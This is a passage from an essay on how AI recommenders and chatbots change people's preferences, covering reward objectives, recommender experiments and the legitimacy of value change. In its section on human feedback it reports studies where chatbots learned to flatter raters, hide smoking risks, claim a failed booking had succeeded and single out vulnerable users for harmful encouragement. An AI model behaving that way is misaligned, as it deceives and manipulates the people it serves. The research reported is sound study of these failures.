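| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | Learning a person's preferences once, then optimising them over long conversations | Can lock people in, and can still change them |
| Natural-shift reward | The selves she would have had under inaction | Some proposals for safer recommenders | Gives no credit for improving on natural drift, and can still change her |
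| Constrained real-time reward | The self living through each step, but only under policies with no influence | None; a new proposal | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Recommenders that predict the next click | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One self the designer selects, perhaps an idealised one | Methods that correct for biases in people's choices | Requires a contested choice of self |
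| Pareto-unanimous reward | Every self she could become | None; a new proposal | Gives each possible self a veto |

Maximizing real-time reward can go against the wishes of both a person's current self and her future self. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person now rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the person she would become rates them at 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction by 5. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect what the two selves agree on. Bykvist's example of two lives has the same structure, but he sided with the life that the person would like more while leading it. These positions may be compatible, because Bykvist asked which life is better for someone, not whether an outsider may move her into it.

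Natural-shift reward allows for ordinary growth. An assistant for a fifteen-year-old would gradually come to serve the adult she would have become without the assistant. Designers would have to estimate from data how her preferences would have developed.

Under Pareto-unanimous reward, a policy π is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total by that self's ratings. From the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it could not improve for any self without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. No common scale is necessary, because each self compares only its own totals.

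This objective extends the earlier double test and has the same main problem. The system could still push Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent into adopting a child, although he would come to value his life far less.

It also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the system could get the woman better pay for her piecework, which she would favour under both rows of her table. If the sect on the farm teaches that money corrupts, the convert she could become might object. As long as the system could send her to the farm, that objection blocks the raise, even if it never would send her there.

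The next table shows what each objective recommends. The woman's results assume that the system must keep her in one place for twelve months and that her tastes change after the first month. Her options also include the sect's farm, which she rates at 1 before conversion and 15 afterwards. Derek is a reluctant poet whose case is discussed below.

| Objective | Bob or Diana | Derek | Clickbait or news | The woman |
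|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Do nothing | News, with clickbait at the last step | Farm |
| Final | Influence | Influence until the last step | News | Farm |
| Initial | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait | Home |
| Natural-shift | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait | Home |
| Constrained | Do nothing | Do nothing | News | Home |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Influence | Clickbait | Home |
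| Privileged | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Pareto-unanimous | Do nothing | Do nothing | News | Home |

The two objectives that avoid trouble in the Bob, Derek and clickbait cases always recommend inaction, so they would also leave Diana on the couch. Only privileged reward could send the woman to the workshop, and only if the designer had already decided to judge the options by the preferences she would have there. Real-time reward would send her to the farm, which scores 166 over the year, compared with 138 for the workshop and 120 for home.

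### Serving the first self

A system that optimizes initial reward can still gain by changing people, even though their new tastes never enter the score. Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest on his own, the system will show him more until he is a conspiracy theorist again, an effect called reward lock-in. Updating the system's picture of him every few months might not help, because if the system has kept his preferences the same, he will give the same answers as before.

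The woman could be locked into her old preferences too. Suppose a cousin finds her a job at the workshop and she comes to love it. A system that still used her old ratings would keep trying to bring her back to piecework.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking video game, where a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and doing either task makes her like it more. Suppose she starts out caring only about deliveries. Whether the robot serves her initial tastes or real-time reward, it would not leave her to find out for herself what she likes. If it serves her initial tastes, it would stop her from adding a single onion, even when that would raise the score, in case she came to enjoy the task. If it serves real-time reward, it would block the plates until she took up onions, because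 each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked onions.

A system that optimizes initial reward can also change the person whose tastes it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it and rates each step at −10. A system that serves Derek's original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Even a rating of −10,000 would not change its choice, because it ignores the ratings he gives as a poet.

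Under final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop, so that he ends up admiring poets and judges all the steps he spent writing by that standard.

Carroll and colleagues regard pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. Derek did say he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so helping him start seems defensible. Keeping him at it is harder to justify once he has tried it and no longer wants to be a poet.

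### Does human feedback serve the later self?

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts which answers people will favour. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training resembles final reward. A rater reads an answer before judging it, so each word could affect her state of mind when she judges it. A chatbot can then be rewarded for anything that wins her over, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward facts. This would help explain why chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

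They acknowledge that this interpretation stretches the idea of preference change, since it treats a few seconds of reading as a change of self. If a whole answer counts as one step instead, the same training looks myopic. If developers fit the reward model once and then optimise it over long conversations, the training looks more like initial reward.

These comparisons also make the idealised assumptions that the system's observations reveal the rater's state of mind, that different raters change in the same ways, and that the training covers all the relevant situations. If any of these assumptions fails, the reward model blends the judgements of many people at many moments. A chatbot trained on it then serves a mixture of preferences that may not match anyone's, either before or after exposure.

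The rater and the user are also usually different people. Someone who rates a stranger's conversation about a workshop job is neither the woman before the placement nor the woman after it. Even if training rewards persuading the rater, it may not serve the woman's later preferences. The final-reward reading helps explain why training rewards persuasion, but it is weaker as an answer to whose preferences the chatbot serves.

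When developers train on feedback from users themselves, the rater and the user are the same person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

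One set of simulated conversations closely resembles the problem of exposure. Users wonder whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead enjoy it and may then rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In another set, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

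Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving the others sensible advice. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

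Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users' reactions, and they call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit approval of this kind where it exists, but not how common such approval is. Most of the approval also came from flattered or deceived users whose tastes had not changed. The smoking conversations are the closest to a test of final reward, because the chatbot gained from an experience that users approved of only afterwards.

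### What the framework leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. In the woman's case, the system would know the second row of her table before she goes to the workshop. They argue that this assumption strengthens their negative conclusion, because choosing an objective remains hard even with complete knowledge. That seems right, but it gives little practical guidance to a designer who doesn't know the second row.

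The inaction policy is also hard to define. A news recommender has to display something, so Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait example, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. For someone who has just left school and needs a first job, every suggestion would be an intervention, and making no suggestion could be the most damaging choice. Three of the eight objectives refer directly to inaction, so defining it differently could change which policy is best under them.

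The examples have a few states and use invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often or how badly it would fail with real people.

Another limitation, which matters more for the woman, is that the reward functions rate steps in the world but can't directly rate a change from one θ to another. Suppose she says she would enjoy the workshop but doesn't want to become someone who enjoys it. The system could record this only by lowering her rating of the workshop, which would look the same as a dislike of the noise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions should let people rate such changes explicitly. A system could then distinguish a woman who minded the noise from one who minded the change and, for instance, offer the first a quieter workshop.

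### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the search for the right self to serve starts from the mistaken assumption that an AI system should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of the person or people it serves. They call views of this kind preferentist. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and do so differently in different contexts. They conclude that preferences are evidence of what matters to someone but should not be the target.

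Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fixed reward function can work for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade quality against cost. They also accept that when someone is only discovering her own tastes, a system can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. But when her values themselves change, neither her earlier nor her later preferences need be better informed. Pettigrew proposes averaging over her selves at different times, which requires deciding how much weight each self gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores the unity of her life.

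They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it is uncertain about what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is better. It leaves room for their values to develop and does not manipulate them. Such an assistant would describe the workshop accurately to the woman, tell her that women who go there often come to prefer it, and leave the decision to her.

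Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think existing training already works partly in this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they would personally like. On this account, the ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants. This reading of the ratings competes with the final-reward reading, but it doesn't remove the incentive to persuade, because a rater trying to judge truthfulness can still give a high mark to a confident falsehood.

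The proposal suits an assistant that talks to its user more than it suits a system that filters her options. If the job-matching system can show the woman only ten vacancies out of thousands, it has to rank them, and advice to remain neutral doesn't specify how. The proposal also leaves open which ways of changing a person are acceptable, and so which standards a good assistant should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to settle those standards collectively.

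### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often state the same problem without saying which self an AI should serve. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither, and say it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or only wavered. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI companion should satisfy its user's present wishes or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfying people's preferences doesn't show whether a system respected their agency or shaped what they came to want.

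Other research helps systems keep up with changing preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers a person's current preferences from a few recent examples, without retraining, and uses her response times as additional evidence. This could reduce lock-in, but the model would serve her latest preferences however she came to have them.

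Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model to study lock-in across a population. Each user has values V, and each user's assistant has an estimate M of those values. At every step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant's influence pulls V towards M with strength α, and experience pulls V with strength w towards E, the values that best fit current conditions. Friends and random exploration also affect V.

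If we leave out friends and chance, and let E move steadily by *v* per step, these rules imply that a person's values eventually trail E by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, someone without an assistant trails by 0.1. If α is 0.2 and the assistant updates slowly, with λ at 0.05, she trails by 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.14. The slow assistant holds her back just because it relies on an outdated picture of her. She may not notice, because people in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, and she and the assistant can fall behind together.

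Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. They assume in their model that assistants pull users towards their past values, so the model can show what would follow from such a pull but not how strong it is in practice. They also measure success by closeness to E, though they say they are not making an ethical claim and that resisting social change is sometimes right. Nobody has supplied an E in the woman's case. An assistant that updated quickly would stop sending her piecework soon after she came to love the workshop. If she had joined the sect instead, it would adapt to the sect's teaching just as fast.

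## Can a recommender predict how it will change its users' preferences?

Most of the rules considered so far require the system to know the woman's later ratings, the second row of her table, before she forms them. A system that averages her earlier and later ratings must know whether she would come to rate the workshop at 12 or only at 7, because at 7 it would not send her there under any weighting. A system that asks for her consent should be able to tell her what she would be consenting to. Even a system that judges everything by her original ratings has to predict what she will choose once her tastes have changed.

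*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender whose objective includes a penalty for harm. If the recommender treats users' tastes as fixed instead of predicting how it will change them, the penalty may make no difference to its best policy. Alternating between improving the recommendations for current tastes and updating the tastes is a natural fix, but the paper proves that this can end arbitrarily far from the best policy.

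### Learning how tastes move

Earlier simulations of recommenders mostly relied on hand-written rules for how users' preferences change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning how preferences change from records of what people saw and picked. A designer could then estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it.

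As in matrix factorisation, an item's value to a user is a product u·x, with *u* for her preferences and *x* for the item. But here *u* can change after every recommendation, and nobody observes it. The method has three steps:

1. The designer assumes a rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues use the choice formula from the first section, adjusted for how common each kind of item is in the feed.
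2. A neural network reads a user's history up to some point and outputs probabilities for her next preferences. The choice rule turns these into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list of items. Training adjusts the network until the picks that people really made become likely.
3. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it produce a list, draws a pick at random from the predicted probabilities, adds the pick to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of her preferences at any later date.

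For the job-matching system, the histories would come from women who had received various vacancies. If women who took workshop jobs later stopped accepting piecework, the network could learn that pattern and forecast something like the second row for a woman still at home. If no earlier system had offered such jobs, the forecast would be a guess. Carroll and colleagues hope that real records will come from many recommenders, which would make large gaps less common.

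Existing users pose a further problem because earlier recommenders have already influenced their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices. A simulation can start from that estimate and show how her preferences might have developed if she had used a different recommender from the beginning.

### Which changes count as safe?

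Predicting a change in preferences does not settle whether the change is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues list a few ways preferences might develop that they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat departures from these as a warning, without defining which changes are bad.

One baseline is the user's initial preferences, and the other is her "natural preference shifts", meaning how her preferences would develop under a recommender that showed items at random. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare her with a version of herself who could see and take in all existing content. They use a random feed as a practical substitute because it at least removes the recommender's influence over what she sees. The random feed has the same role as inaction in the natural-shift objective.

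They measure the departure from a baseline by

D = Σ (u·x − s·x),

where *x* is what she picks at each step under the new recommender, *u* is her preferences at that step, and *s* is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. The sum runs over all steps, and the designer averages it over many simulated runs. D is large when she likes her picks much more than her baseline self would have liked them. For each month that the woman spends at the workshop once she rates it at 12, measuring from her initial preferences adds 12 − 6 = 6.

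D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent, a man who adopts comes to rate parenthood at 12 but would have rated it at 128 had he stayed child-free, so D is −116. Judged by D alone, his loss would count as better than no change.

During training, the designer subtracts a multiple of D for each baseline from the engagement the recommender tries to maximise. If each multiple is a third, the result is the average of three valuations of the same picks, by the user's preferences at the time, her initial preferences and her natural ones. This is a version of Pettigrew's weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on selves whom the new recommender has not influenced. The designer again sets the weights, which Carroll and colleagues made equal.

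### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because forecasts of hidden preferences can be checked only if the true preferences are known. The simulation adapts a model by Bernheim and colleagues in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Simulated users also overestimate how often they will see content that is already common in their feed. For example, if 60% of a feed is sport and 40% is music, a user expects about 77% of the next feed to be sport.

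Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value falls as its direction moves away from the user's. Users start at around 130 degrees. Users at 80 and 270 degrees are more reliable at picking items they like than users at nearby points, and the effect is much stronger at 270. A recommender can therefore earn more engagement by moving users to 270 degrees. But a user at 130 degrees gives an item at 270 degrees a value of −0.77, while a user who has moved all the way to 270 gives it 1.

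The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues then compared recommenders that looked only one step ahead with others trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon. The following totals are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, with small differences due to rounding:

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
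|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty pushed users into a narrow region far from where they began. The short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The total for the long-horizon recommender without the penalty was 35% below the short-horizon total, which was 40% below the total for the long-horizon recommender with the penalty. Under a random feed, users drifted towards 80 degrees instead.

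The total in the last column is also what the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise, so their high totals show that the training worked but not that the total measures what is good for people. By engagement alone, the long-horizon recommender ranks first and its penalised version last. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept.

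The figures in the table also come from training and scoring with the simulated users' true rules of change. When Carroll and colleagues relied on the learned network instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. It forecast a total of 15.15 for the penalised recommender, close to the true 15.52, but 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than double the true 3.36. It predicted that users' natural selves would on balance like what the unpenalised recommender led them to pick (a score of 1.48), when they would have disliked it (−1.83).

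So the forecast was least accurate for the recommender that a designer would most need to be warned about. The training data may partly explain this. In half of the histories, the feed contained an even spread of all content four times out of five, so the data included many users in nearly random conditions and few whom a recommender had persistently pushed in one direction.

### What picks can reveal

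With real users, a designer would not know the choice rule either. The designer could infer from someone's picks only the product of how reliably she chooses and how much more she values one option than another. Suppose the woman picks piecework over a workshop job three times in four, and a year later nine times in ten. In the choice formula, that product has doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2. Her preference for piecework over the workshop may have become twice as strong, or it may be unchanged and she now chooses twice as reliably.

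Carroll and colleagues argue that separating the two is too hard without assuming a choice rule. When they tried a rule that was wrong about where on the circle users choose reliably, the forecasts stayed close to the best possible, though larger errors in the rule made them worse. A wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting picks it had not seen. Designers can observe picks, so they could use these prediction errors to improve the rule.

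Even if a network predicted people's choices perfectly, its estimate of their preferences could still be wrong. If it predicts with certainty that someone is indifferent between two jobs, it gives each an even chance of being chosen. It gives the same chances if it predicts that she is equally likely to love the first and hate the second or to do the reverse. Carroll and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their simulation, where they could choose a form for the network's output that suited preferences on a circle, but nobody knows what form would suit a person's feelings about work.

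People also pick things for reasons that no simple rule covers. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) that someone may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true. Since October 2026, Facebook has let users describe their interests in their own words, which might help to tell these cases apart. But Facebook combines these descriptions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what should happen when users' later behaviour conflicts with what they have asked for.

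### A random feed is also an exposure

The natural baseline is not neutral, because even a random feed shows a user things she would not otherwise have seen, and those things can change her. What she sees also depends on what people have made. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which posts will spread and gradually change what they post. A random sample of current posts would therefore still reflect past ranking.

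Turning an algorithm off does not restore the baseline either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that after the algorithm was off, people kept following the accounts they had found through it. It also reports no effect on which party people identified with.

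This is evidence from real people that a recommender can change what they care about. It also suggests caution about earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which found that turning an algorithm off had little effect on political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those experiments could not establish whether earlier exposure had already had an effect. A designer who treated people's preferences with the algorithm switched off as "natural" could be measuring a new recommender against the effects of the old one.

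The choice of baseline matters even more for someone who has had few options. Consider a month after the woman's tastes have adjusted, and suppose that without the system she would have stayed at home and kept the valuations in her first row. The three valuations add up to 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 for piecework and 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 for the workshop, so the penalised system keeps her at home. If her 10 for piecework reflects years without alternatives, the penalty protects a preference that deprivation produced.

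A random feed of vacancies might have included workshop jobs. Let *q* be the chance that she would have taken one and come to love it. The average rating by her natural self is then 10 − 6*q* for piecework and 6 + 6*q* for the workshop, so the totals become 30 − 6*q* and 24 + 6*q*. The workshop has the higher total if *q* is above a half. The penalty would therefore let the system widen the options of women who would probably have come to love workshop jobs anyway under a random feed. If a woman's family would have made her refuse such jobs, *q* would be low, and the system would leave her in piecework.

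Carroll and colleagues mean departures from the baseline to prompt an investigation, and they accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. That is reasonable when someone investigates the warnings. But once the penalty is part of training, the system learns not to offer the workshop, and nobody receives a warning to investigate.

*Constructive Alignment* makes the baseline depend on the context, and minimal intervention is only one option. It would limit both how far and how quickly a system may change someone. When preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people would do in a fixed situation under the two policies. This avoids guessing at the woman's feelings, but it wouldn't distinguish a change in her tastes from a change in her family's attitude.

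### Users who push back

The simulated users of 2022 have no wish to stay as they are and never try to outwit the feed, but some real users do. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a music recommender in which some participants learned that it relied on their likes, and others that it relied on how long they listened. Both groups changed their behaviour, and almost half of the participants said they definitely do such things on real platforms. If a person skips a song she enjoys to stop the system from sending ten more like it, any rule that treats her choices as evidence of her current tastes will misjudge them.

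*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who limit their clicks to protect their opinions. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After a click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended content. Without a click, the average includes only the first two.

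Suppose a user starts at −1, firmly against a proposal, and the platform keeps sending her articles at +1. The weights are 0.3 on her initial opinion, 0.2 on her current opinion and 0.5 on the article. If she clicks on everything, her opinion moves to 0, then 0.2, and settles at 0.25, mildly in favour. If she then stops clicking, it falls to −0.5, −0.8 and −0.92 and approaches −1. She could also click less only when her opinion has drifted too far from where it started. If she tolerates a drift of 0.5, her opinion would end up between −1 and −0.5, and she could still read some of the articles.

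In the sequel, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users are harder to isolate from the platform's influence because friends who keep clicking pass it on to those who have stopped. Each time a user's opinion is further from its starting point than the tolerance allows, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number. If both the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from that starting point, the probability shrinks towards zero, which frees her from the feed's direct influence but not from her friends'.

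In both models, people return to their original opinions when they stop clicking. The users of X who kept following their new accounts show one way that can fail. Both models also subtract any remaining drift from the person's utility, so change counts as a loss by assumption. By that measure, the woman would lose by coming to love the workshop, even if she had gone there hoping to. The models are more useful as a warning about forecasts, since a network trained on people who clicked freely would overestimate how far a new recommender could move people who had learned to be careful.

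### Sleep reminders that kept people awake

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows that a forecast can be far off when it ignores the recommender's own learning. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a week-long campaign from 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users until each user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others.

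The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it by 14.75%, and increased total use by 2.18%. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the estimated increase in night use among people who saw one because of the campaign was much larger, at 93%. In the eighth week after the campaign, the treated group's night use was still 3.6% higher.

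According to Luo and colleagues, the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, a case of exposure bias. People's responses to the reminders provided the missing evidence of their interest, and the recommender adjusted. Games, anime and sport, which tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos, gained a larger share of recommendations, while news and books lost some. This resembles preference discovery, except that the recommender, rather than the user, discovered the preference.

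In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown. Luo and colleagues think this was probably because the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, rather than because people's tastes had changed. They point out that the increase was not concentrated in categories close to celebrity content, and that viewing of live streams did not change. They cannot rule out that the reminders made people more attached to the platform.

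The experiment therefore tests forecasts of behaviour better than it tests forecasts of taste. A designer with only the usage records could easily have concluded that the campaign had given people a taste for staying up late. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) separates these problems, noting that a recommender can have a biased picture of its users even if their preferences never change.

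If Luo and colleagues are right that people's preferences stayed the same while the platform got better at keeping them awake, D would be zero and the safe-shift penalty would have had no effect. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether this left anyone worse off.

### Recommending nothing when in doubt

Another way to handle a poor forecast is to recommend something only when it will probably help. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, test two such rules on simulated city dwellers looking for somewhere to go after work. An outing's utility is its enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. One rule allows a suggestion only if the probability of non-negative utility exceeds a threshold. The other allows it only if the expected regret, the shortfall in utility from the best available outing, is small enough.

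They simulated 250 people for 60 days and assessed the last day:

| Recommender | Average utility | Opportunities with no suggestion | People worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 100% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 33% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule, threshold 0.6 | 0.231 | 62% | 32.2% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 45% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 41% | 27.8% |

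The two rules closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of people's tastes. Even with perfect knowledge, the recommender left more than a quarter of people worse off, partly because it did not account for traffic.

A stricter probability threshold was not always better. At 0.9 or more, the system made no suggestions, and people went back to choosing for themselves.

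The residents in Uğurel and Yabe's simulation have settled tastes that the recommender gradually learns, so the rules do not specify whether to measure regret by a person's tastes before or after exposure. Sending the woman to the workshop has a regret of 4 by her first row, because she would rather be at home, and no regret by her second. A regret rule with a limit of 1 would therefore withhold the workshop if it used the first row and suggest it if it used the second. Withholding the workshop would also leave the second row unknown, since the simulated recommender gets feedback only from suggestions that people accept.

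### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users have become more elaborate since 2022. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models to simulate users. Each simulated user has a profile of its tastes, a memory of its past choices and a routine for revising the profile as its history grows. This design drops the circle and its two attractive points, but it relies instead on a language model to predict how people change.

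In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that such simulators generally produce realistic short-term responses but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. Their own simulator tracks three hidden states for each user and reproduced the target behaviour more closely than simulators that relied on prompts alone. A simulator that matches users' behaviour may still get their tastes wrong. According to *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to whether simulated users behave as specified. A trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses can also affect what it prefers.

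Experiments on real users are more trustworthy but usually measure something narrower. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week Netflix experiment that gave extra prominence to different kinds of title in eight groups of about a million users each. The results help to estimate how displaying titles more prominently affects what people watch, and so to test a choice rule, but they do not show whether anyone's tastes changed.

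Bied and colleagues came closer to the woman's situation when they emailed lists of vacancies to 102,314 job seekers in March 2022 and to another 150,000 in June 2023. They randomly assigned people to lists from different algorithms, but everyone got a list. The experiments can therefore show which algorithm people responded to best, but not how their preferences would have developed without a list.

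A job-matching service could go further by offering workshop jobs to a random half of the women willing to consider them, and asking everyone to rate both kinds of work beforehand and a year later. That would give a real estimate of the average second row, but the average might still be a poor guide to any one woman's ratings. If half of the women who took the jobs later rated the workshop 20 and half rated it 4, the average would be 12, and a service that predicted 12 for each newcomer would be wrong about all of them.

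## How can a system offer new options without choosing a person's tastes?

Even if the system could perfectly forecast the woman's later ratings, it would still have to choose between those and her earlier ones. Another approach is to look at how her ratings changed. If she tried the workshop out of curiosity and stayed because she liked it, we may not object to the change, whichever ratings we would have favored. If somebody had drugged her until she liked it, her contentment would not reassure us much.

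### Three people who come to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann develops this approach in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures behind an institution's power, not the merits of its decisions. A change in someone's values can likewise be legitimate or illegitimate because of how it came about. We can then object to a change without first deciding whether the new values are better.

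Ammann's character Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts and eventually loves jazz. Another character, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case. Ammann thinks the main difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. He also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on an inkling of a value one can't yet fully appreciate.

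Finley's case is less clear. A recommender keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no inkling to follow, and the company's revenue probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's life. Ammann counts this as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, though it is the case that most resembles what value learners do.

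A person may welcome a change that she did not understand beforehand. Suppose the woman takes the workshop job for the wage, without knowing that it will alter what she wants from a working day, and is later glad that it did. She did not choose the change, but she could have left the job on any day. By this standard the change looks mostly legitimate, though it would look less so if she owed the employer money.

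Parenthood is a harder case, because a father who chose freely still can't turn back halfway. If the ability to turn back were essential to legitimacy, most parents' love for their children would be suspect, which is hard to believe. Ammann accepts that requiring legitimacy will rule out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful by pressing a button, but she thinks that dropping the requirement would risk much worse. Her answer is more convincing for the button than for the father, since he at least decided for himself to do something he couldn't undo.

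### A form with no line for company

Ammann also worries about AI systems that prevent legitimate change. A society that arbitrarily kept people away from pursuits that might change them would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives. Drawing on Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds, as well as to act on what they currently believe.

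A system can weaken this ability without manipulating anyone. When people express a value as a simple measure, they may start to notice only what the measure covers, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value collapse". Students who concentrate on their grades, for instance, may stop paying attention to their own curiosity. Ammann applies the idea to a firm that screens job applications with AI. A human recruiter may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm wants something it had never written down. An AI system that applies the written criteria more strictly would discard that application.

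The job-matching service could do the same to the woman. Suppose it asks her to rate the importance of pay, hours and quiet, then scores every vacancy on those three things. The workshop's main attraction might be the company of the other women, which the form leaves out. Updating her answers every month would not help, because she would be rating the same three things. Unlike in reward lock-in, her ratings are current, but the categories stop her from finding out that something else matters to her.

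Ammann acknowledges that measures are useful, since a school could hardly compare pupils' work across subjects without grades. The danger is in using a measure to decide everything a person gets to see.

### Five conditions on influence

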